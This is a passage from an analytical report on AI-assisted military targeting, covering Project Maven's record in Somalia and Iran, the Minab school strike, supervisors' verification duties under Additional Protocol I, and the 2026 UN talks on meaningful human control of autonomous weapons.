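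Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
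| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row is based on about nine strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second, so few that chance alone could easily produce the difference.

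The number of strikes may have risen for reasons unrelated to software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. But one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so the software probably contributed to the increase too.

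Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it "nigh impossible" to establish the software's part in enough cases. The analysis supports its narrower claim that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise. It also counts dead and injured civilians rather than wrong identifications. The two counts can differ because a strike on a correctly identified commander can kill a family next door, and a strike on a wrongly identified warehouse at night may kill nobody.

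A few figures exist on how well the software performed. Manson's book puts the detection accuracy of the first models below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old by the standards of computer vision and are a poor guide to the version in use today. They also don't give the base rate of wrong identifications a supervisor faces, because a low score may reflect objects the program missed as well as those it mislabelled.

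According to the same article, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. A supervisor who used the displayed confidence to decide how closely to check would have approved most of its errors.

### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from a video detector into the system American commanders used to assemble their targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that there were more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. After the first day, that is an average of roughly 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes. In July the head of US Central Command reportedly told Washington that the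 list of targets was mostly exhausted.

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the attack to two cruise missiles. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

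The preliminary military inquiry found that officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the military base next door, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. A Washington Post report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also points to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Anyone who checked the coordinates against the database would have found that they matched, so the Minab strike looks like a common-source error.

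But it seems someone could have caught the error. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, people in the system knew that some entries were years old. The entry's age would have been reason enough for a supervisor to hold the target back for a new check, even without recognising a school from above.

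Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations can all be true, but they call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence calls for better upkeep of the database, and ignored warnings call for someone with the authority to stop a strike. Reliance on AI is a cause only if supervisors had evidence that the target was wrong and would have used it if they had not been reassured by the software's output. The published accounts do not establish this.

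Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a September 2026 article in Outlook India. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Even if they are right, a program working as designed can pass on an old database entry unchanged and put it in front of a commander much sooner than staff working by hand would. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error.

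At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law that only required a person to approve each strike would not address this concern, since nobody has suggested that the strike on Minab went ahead without approval.

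As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own account of the strike. In March the White House confirmed that investigations were under way and said that the Defense Department would publish a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Investigators then interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit the defence secretary's travel money until they appeared. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered reports that officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3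 November. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the public evidence about the check consists of leaks from people who may have their own reasons for blaming the database, the software or a rival office.

### The case that review remains substantial

Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that critics have misunderstood how targeting works. In his account, software sorts and ranks information, but analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target, and a commander decides and bears responsibility. Army doctrine treats targeting as a repeated cycle in which commanders keep the final say. On this view, stories of strikes approved within seconds describe only the last step of the process.

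The figure of 1,000 targets in a day measures the pace of strikes, not the pace of human review. Many of those targets were probably on lists that analysts had compiled over weeks or years, and a fixed site such as an air base does not need to be identified again each day. Reviewers with different jobs can also catch different errors. For example, a lawyer may ask what a building is used for when the analyst has checked only its coordinates.

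In Minab, however, the problem was an old listing. Fecteau blames flawed intelligence and the fog of war rather than AI, and writes that human operators still validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If they did, people completed the full review and approved a strike on a school. The more thorough that review was, the less this case supports relying on human review as a safeguard. The argument also isn't based on any measurement. Doctrine shows who must review a target, but not how long reviewers spend on it or how often they reject one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small window to review the intelligence, but he offers no measurement either.

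Fecteau ultimately concedes much of the critics' worry. He fears that recommendations that seem statistically certain lead operators to increasingly confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He is very likely right, but a person also confirmed the Patriot engagements in 2003.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. The companies were describing their own products and gave no error rates. Still, an operator watching through a drone's camera sees the target more closely as the drone approaches and can turn it away late in the flight, while someone who approves a cruise missile target from a list has no such chance to check again.

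### The records that would measure the check

Lewis thinks the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. One such check is the report on civilian harm that Congress requires from the Defense Department. In its latest report, the department accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But a review of civilian harm can miss wrong strikes that hurt nobody, and a list of strikes leaves out proposals that supervisors refused.

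Those refusals are essential. The table compares the first supervisor from the earlier example with one who refuses 160 proposals at random but uses a better program.

| | Can usually tell | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals among 1,000 | 100 | 36 |
| Proposals refused | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong targets among the 840 approved | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong proposals among the 160 refused | 70 | 6 |

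An inspector who investigated every strike would find 30 wrong targets in both cases and might conclude that both supervisors were doing well. Only the last row distinguishes them. A random sample of 40 refusals would be enough to show the difference, since it should contain 17 or 18 wrong proposals in the first case and one or two in the second. Refused targets are also easier to investigate in one respect, because no strike has destroyed the evidence.

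A useful log would start when the software proposes a target, not when the strike happens. It would record what the software displayed, which version produced it, and the source and date of each piece of data behind it. Investigators of the Minab strike could use those dates to search for every other approved target that relied on equally old data. The log would also show when the supervisor opened the file, what else they consulted and when they decided, which would settle most of the argument about 20-second checks.

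Supervisors would also have to record why they refused a target. They may refuse a correctly identified target because too many people live nearby or because no aircraft is free, and counting such refusals as caught errors would make the check look more effective than it is. Recorded reasons such as "wrong vehicle" or "source out of date" would show what supervisors noticed and whether the same fault keeps recurring.

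The final entry in the log is what the target turned out to be. People who did not take part in the decision establish this for a random sample of approvals and refusals. Armies will not publish such logs during a war, and they have good reason to keep sources and locations secret, but totals reveal neither. If the Pentagon disclosed only which strikes had begun with a Maven detection, Airwars could divide the 153 strikes in Somalia into two groups and compare them under the same rules of engagement.

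## What the law of armed conflict requires the supervisor to verify

The law of armed conflict obliges armies to verify targets, though not to publish logs of this kind. Under the main rule, Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also verify that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack.

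The Protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States or Israel. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, in which case it would apply to all states and in civil wars.

### The words of Article 57

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that most states now take a wider view. Under the British military manual, the duty can fall on anyone with some discretion over the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. A supervisor who can refuse a proposal has that discretion. If the supervisor has orders to approve every man on the list, the duty rests mainly on whoever gave the orders.

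In Sari's analysis, verification requires someone to gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirm that the object about to be attacked is the one the information describes. If software proposes a lorry as an ammunition carrier, the information might be a drone image and an intercepted call. An analyst checks whether the call is recent and the caller credible. A lawyer or commander decides that carrying shells to the front makes a lorry a military objective. Someone then has to make sure the missile is aimed at that lorry and not the next one in the queue.

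A supervisor with a good picture can easily forget to ask whether it is reliable, and so miss errors that come from a shared source. Denmark's manual addresses this by requiring several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. Having two reviewers read the same file would not meet that requirement.

The duty to verify applies to the particular object. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but the supervisor must still check that the object in the yellow box is a launcher. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in the *Strugar* case of 2005, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges did not accept as a defence that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

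The law requires an army to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so an army that made every feasible check can hit the wrong building without breaking the rule. One early draft would have required planners to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on a duty of effort. Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The military considerations include the danger to troops sent to take a closer look and other demands on the same drone.

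Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Wolf gives the example of a slower method of classifying targets that halves errors. If 20% of proposals are wrong, the method removes 100 errors from every 1,000 proposals, but if 1% are wrong, it removes only five. The same delay might be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second, so the law may require less checking as the machine becomes more accurate.

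This reading is open to challenge because "practically possible" sounds stricter than "worthwhile", and because the army weighs its own military burdens against harm to civilians. Wolf says the two need not be proportionate, but offers no other way to compare them.

The duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves out. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Sari explains that the drafters dealt separately with those who launch an attack because earlier observations may be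 wrong and circumstances may have changed.

The duty to cancel covers people who had no part in choosing the target, such as a pilot who only has to release a missile at coordinates sent by software. But the duty arises only when a reason to cancel becomes "apparent", and a pilot who sees only the coordinates is unlikely to notice one.

### Doubt and the reasonable commander

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, that person counts as one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is in military use, it is presumed not to be. This second presumption helps only if someone knows what the building normally is, so it doesn't protect a school that a database lists as part of a military base until somebody notices that it is a school.

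Neither article states how much doubt is enough. Sari collects several answers:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| Britain | The person gets the benefit of the doubt only if it is substantial |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | The attacker must have reasonable certainty |
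| United States | The attacker must have an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation |

In the earlier example, 900 of a program's 1,000 proposals were correct. Judged only by that average, every proposal would meet Norway's standard before anyone had looked at it. The rules on doubt can therefore leave a supervisor with very little to do. The duty to verify is more demanding because it requires feasible checks even when the target is probably lawful.

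Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, rejects the idea of a fixed threshold in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). In Schmitt's view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and the greater the harm from a mistake, the less. Schmitt does not put this into numbers, but a rough version is

p > H / (H + V),

where p is the probability that the target is a military objective, V the value of attacking it if it is, and H the harm if it is not. If a mistake is four times as bad as a success is good, p must exceed 80 per cent. Schmitt would also discount the value if the attack may not have the desired effect. If the chance of that effect is only one half, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

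If the formula's balance alone set the threshold, a target worth four times the harm of a mistake would lower it to 20 per cent, and the attacker could strike someone who was probably a civilian. Schmitt avoids this result by also requiring the attacker to conclude that the target is a military objective. The balance can then make the standard stricter for a risky attack, but a target's high value cannot remove the need for that conclusion.

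Courts set the minimum by what a reasonable commander would have believed. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had led the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The judges held that nobody may attack a person when "it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's position and the information available to the attacker at the time. An attack based on a reasonable belief can therefore be lawful even if the belief turns out to be false, but an honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it.

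The duty to verify depends heavily on what information counts as available. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on information from all sources reasonably available to them. A warning that a commander left unread would still seem to count as available. If officials did ignore warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, any judgement of whether the decision was reasonable should take those warnings into account.

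A program's confidence score is good evidence for a target identification only if testers have checked such scores against the correct answers. The experimental US Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence was right about 25 per cent of the time. A commander might have sincerely relied on its display, but a reasonable commander would have asked how it performed in the field. If most officers come to accept such scores without asking, a court that looks to ordinary military practice may find that reasonable, which would weaken the standard.

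### The American version of the duty

Until 2023 the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 edition reversed this and requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. If they have no information about whether someone is a combatant, they must treat that person as a civilian.

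The same edition added a section on feasible precautions. Its first example is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target, and it also calls for confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the intended one. Caroline Krass, the department's General Counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance". The Manual permits attacks despite some doubt if commanders decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

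In another part of Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts question whether the presumption is customary law and whether adopting it was prudent. Schmitt supports it but accepts that the word "presumption" could make troops overcautious. The presumption's effect depends on how decision-makers may overcome it, according to an article in Lawfare.

A machine's proposal is itself information that indicates a military objective. If a score alone were enough to rebut the presumption of civilian status, the presumption would no longer apply whenever the software proposed a target. For a supervisor, the review of accuracy and reliability is therefore more important than the presumption, because it requires someone to ask what the score is based on.

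The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not fill this gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The general law of targeting still applies to such software.

### Precautions before the supervisor sees a proposal

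Israel says that it verifies targets proposed by software in the same way as any others. Wolf argues that this may not be enough, because the software creates risks that an army can reduce only at earlier stages. The argument rests on the purpose of Article 57. If the duty in that article covered only the decision that members of an armed group are lawful targets, a careless method of finding those members could undo that decision.

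Lawyers and commanders first decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets. As far as Wolf can tell, armies do not use software for this step. They then choose a method of classification, and if an older method makes fewer mistakes than the software, they may have to use the older one even though it takes longer. Wolf adds that software is not necessarily less accurate.

The software recognises a target by certain features. Some are facts that make an attack lawful, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, and others are proxies for such facts. Even a uniform is a proxy for belonging to the enemy's forces, which is what makes soldiers targets, though it is usually a very good one in a war between regular armies. Changing phones often is a much weaker proxy, and developers have to combine many such traits to get a useful prediction.

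Wolf's first precaution for proxies is to find out how often using them leads to the wrong person. Without this error rate, nobody can judge whether the method is lawful or how much a further precaution would help. To measure it for a program like Lavender, whose training data reportedly contain no confirmed civilians, an army would have to investigate a sample of the people the program proposes.

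The threshold for listing someone as a target may matter more than anything the supervisor does. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every specified trait are real targets 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets show every trait. If an armed group has 1,000 members, this strict rule finds 500 of them and wrongly lists about 5 civilians. A looser rule might find 800 members but be right only 90 per cent of the time, so it would wrongly list about 89 civilians. A supervisor who caught 70 per cent of those errors would leave about 27 civilians on the list, more than five times as many as the strict rule produces with nobody checking. A commander may still prefer the looser rule because it finds more members, but the choice has to be part of the assessment of what is feasible.

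Wolf describes two ways the supervisor can catch the remaining errors. One is a plausibility test, in which the supervisor looks at some of the data and judges whether the proposal seems right. This test depends on time, training, working hours and how understandable the system is, and the supervisor can rarely retrace the whole calculation. The other is to check the proposal against a feature that the program did not use. The reported check that a person on Lavender's list was male is a very weak example. A stronger one would be a recent report from a source outside the program's data.

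A textual objection to extending the duty so far back is that Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who selects features years before a war does neither. The duty can still apply indirectly to the engineer's work, because it is usually feasible for a commander who uses the program to ask for its error rate. The commander therefore has a reason to refuse software whose makers cannot supply that rate.

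### Where in the process verification happens

Sari's article is mainly about autonomous weapons, but the process it analyses applies to any target. NATO doctrine narrows a pool of candidates in several stages, each of which contributes to verification.

| Stage | What it adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds and locates a candidate | Whether it is a military objective |
| Development | Collects intelligence in a folder, with legal advice | Whether the sources are sound |
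| Quality control | Tests the accuracy of the intelligence and the credibility of sources | Whether the target is lawful |
| Validation | Decides whether the target in the folder is a military objective | Whether the folder is still correct at the time of attack |
| Commander's approval | Confirms the legal decision and orders the attack | Whether the object in view is the one in the folder |
| Positive identification | Connects the folder to the actual person or object | Whether anything changes before impact |

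So no single approval completes the duty. Validation concerns a description in a file and may come weeks before the strike. When a target appears during an operation, forces carry out the same steps within minutes, often in one small team. A supervisor therefore needs to know which steps others have completed. If software has replaced the analyst who used to test the sources, the supervisor may be the only person left to test them.

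Dividing the work also lets each reviewer assume that someone else checked the source, a risk that Sari's scheme does not remove. The last step may not correct mistakes made in the earlier ones. Sari cites Merel Ekelhof's observation that a single source can sometimes provide a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. If the folder wrongly describes a school as a barracks, confirming that the missile is aimed at the building in the folder makes it more likely that the strike will kill people in the school.

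Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems do more than assist human judgement. Using reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that the systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. They also consider how bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight, and want regulators to give decision-support systems the attention that autonomous weapons already receive.

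Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on reports that Israel disputes, and experiments on automation bias have produced conflicting results. The ICRC also records the argument that such systems can help armies comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. But Dorsey and Bo's main point applies even to careful supervisors, who see only the candidates the program has selected and perhaps only the evidence against those candidates, so someone still has to look for evidence that a man is a civilian.

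### A coarse image, a name from records and twenty seconds

If a vehicle is too far away for the supervisor to tell from the image whether it is military or civilian, the supervisor has to seek whatever further information is feasible to obtain. If the same aircraft carries a higher-resolution lens, not using it would be very hard to justify. The law does not require the supervisor to name the exact type of an enemy tank, but knowing only that a vehicle is a lorry may not be enough to tell whether it is military.

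When a better view is impossible, the supervisor may rely on other evidence, including the program's tested accuracy in similar conditions. If the only evidence were that the program is right about vehicles between houses 60 per cent of the time, its identification would meet Norway's standard but could hardly give the reasonable certainty that France requires. With families nearby and no urgent threat, a reasonable commander would wait.

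A person whom software lists from records alone presents a harder problem. Using proxies is not unlawful in itself, and armies named suspects from files long before they had such software. But in its 2006 *Targeted Killings* judgment, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army must have "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking a direct part in hostilities. The court described the army's burden of proof as heavy. A supervisor who relied on a high score and a glance at the name would fall far short of this standard.

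The supervisor also has to establish that the person at the chosen location is the person on the list. If the list and this identification are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81 per cent of the time. A commander who knows only the accuracy of the list will underestimate the risk of error.

The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a thoroughly examined air base is still on the approved list, and may be all a crew has when a missile is approaching. But a reviewer cannot read a file and judge its sources in 20 seconds, so if nobody else has done that, the army has not verified the target.

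The reason for the hurry matters too. An army that generates more names than its reviewers can read has created its own shortage of time, which it could ease by adding reviewers or raising the threshold. Both have military disadvantages, which the army may consider under Wolf's test. The case for haste is weak when a person has been on a list for weeks, because reviewers could have examined the file before the person's location became known.

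### Whether a person has to do the checking

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Sari disagrees, because the Protocol imposes duties on those who plan or decide on attacks but does not specify what instruments they must use. In Sari's view, a program that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low can give effect to the presumption of civilian status.

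Sari's main argument against the ICRC is that an autonomous weapon chooses its particular target after its operator has activated it, so if a person had to verify that target, no such weapon could ever be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion. The argument is much weaker for decision-support systems, because they propose a specific object before anyone attacks it and a person can still make the legal decision. A state could apply the ICRC's rule to these systems without contradiction.

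Even on Sari's reading, a human check is often required. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. It does not require them when the machine is good enough and checking would take so long that the military advantage would be lost.

However, comparing people with machines can miss what a supervisor adds. In the worked example, the supervisor lowered overall accuracy, preventing 70 wrong strikes but also rejecting 90 valid targets. Because the rule exists to protect civilians, that trade-off will often favour keeping the supervisor.

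The law therefore requires adequate verification, and a person's approval counts only to the extent that it improves the verification. An army does not comply merely by having someone press a button. Automating a step that software performs better, such as checking whether a phone number appears in two databases, does not necessarily break the rule.

### Who answers for an approved error

The law requires feasible efforts to verify a target, so a mistaken strike is not always a violation. If everyone involved made the feasible checks and reasonably believed the target was lawful, the strike may have killed civilians without anyone breaking the rule on verification. When there is a violation, the state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation, whether the mistake began with an analyst, a supervisor or a program.

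Individual criminal liability is much narrower. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which an honest mistake of fact can rule out. The *Galić* judges accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not negligence, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A tired supervisor who approves a convincing but false proposal is therefore unlikely to have committed a war crime, but one who approves everything while knowing that many of the targets are civilians may have.

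Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. But a supervisor who made an honest mistake may not have committed a crime. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example by setting a threshold that the commander knew would put many civilians on the list. This is hard to prove when one office chose the threshold, another maintained the database and a third decided how many targets each reviewer had to process.

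The British manual's test of discretion suggests a fairer way to divide responsibility than assigning it to the last person who approved the strike. A supervisor who had time, independent sources and a real power to refuse should answer for failing to use them. If the supervisor had only 20 seconds and one file, the people who set those limits had far more discretion over whether anyone would notice the error.

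## What meaningful human control adds to the legal duty

The law of armed conflict requires adequate verification, and on Sari's reading a machine can do much of it. Supporters of meaningful human control say people must also keep enough knowledge, time and power over the use of force for their control to be real, even if a machine could verify the target equally well without them. Some accounts seem to require a supervisor who can catch a wrong identification, while others require only someone who understands the system and answers for the result.

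### From a campaign phrase to the United Nations

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its background paper for talks in Geneva bases the phrase on two premises (Article 36, 2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control anything. The second premise describes a supervisor who approves every proposal, so the phrase applied to human checks on machine proposals from the start.

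Critics called "meaningful" vague. The group replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed which elements of control were necessary. It said it had offered the phrase to start that discussion. This is a reasonable way to open a negotiation, but ten years later states still have not agreed on those elements.

States negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. A Group of Governmental Experts handles lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. In its 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes, the group accepted that control over such weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The group later dropped the word "meaningful" from its drafts. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling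 text* (2025), a December draft, instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

No treaty in force requires meaningful human control over weapons. Reuters reported in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were subject to virtually no specific binding standards, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have adopted none since. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms that international law applies to these weapons, but the resolution does not bind states.

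### The Geneva text of September 2026

The December 2025 draft listed measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. A person had to assess the legal obligations, and those responsible had to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The system was not to change its own mission parameters significantly, and people had to be able to deactivate it in time. Elsewhere the draft asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but it did not suggest how to tell whether they had done so.

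The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the provision that dealt most directly with the supervisor's task, which would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

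Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other cuts, including the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In late August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep these requirements, and called adequate predictability and reliability essential for human control to be meaningful. Without traceability, for example, a supervisor has no way to find out that the data behind a proposal are four years old.

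The report still requires control and human judgement, but the word order has changed from the draft's "human judgement and control". Delegates discussing the final version spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to attach "human" to both words, but it still reads the final report as requiring human control as well as human judgement.

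Some states do not think the wording changes anything. Before the report's adoption, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that takes this position can endorse the text without giving its supervisors any more time or information.

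Most target-proposing software is also outside the text's scope. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and a decision-support system does not engage anything. The boundary is less clear for a weapon with several modes. On the last day the group's chair recorded an understanding that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, so a Patriot battery would presumably count even when its crew approves every shot. The ICRC (2026) lists the use of AI in targeting among the trends that could erode existing legal limits, so it does not regard targeting software and autonomous weapons as separate subjects.

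### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account of the meeting by a supporter of a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and early on Saturday 21 November the delegates settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed the same night.

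The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule they cannot adopt one if another state objects. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, but it would not bind states that stayed out.

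### Does control require catching a mistake?

Without an agreed definition, what control demands of a supervisor depends on whose account one follows. Article 36 names four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the objective, the technology and the surroundings.
- People judge and act in time, and can intervene if necessary.
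- Someone is accountable, including those who produced the technology and the information.

The group argues that existing law already supports meaningful human control. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, while a machine programmed to strike certain heat patterns only carries out a process. A person therefore has to make a legal judgement about each specific military objective. This suggests that the person must be able to recognise a bad target, because someone whose decision never depends on the target is hardly judging it. But the paper does not specify how much information or skill is enough, so a well-informed supervisor who tried hard and still missed most of the lookalikes might meet the paper's standard.

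Article 36 also worries that armies will define "attack" so broadly that one decision covers a whole campaign. The same could happen with target lists. A commander who approves 500 names with one signature makes one decision about what may become 500 attacks, months apart and in different places. By the group's argument, someone has to judge each attack using current information. That information may come from many people and machines, but it has to reach whoever makes the judgement. If one office knows the program's error rate, another knows that the source is weak, and only the pilot can see that children are present, nobody can make an informed judgement.

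The ICRC concentrates on limiting what machines may attack. The ICRC (2022) has urged states since 2015 to set limits on autonomous weapons and recommends new binding rules, including a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its August 2026 paper, it called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains military by nature, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

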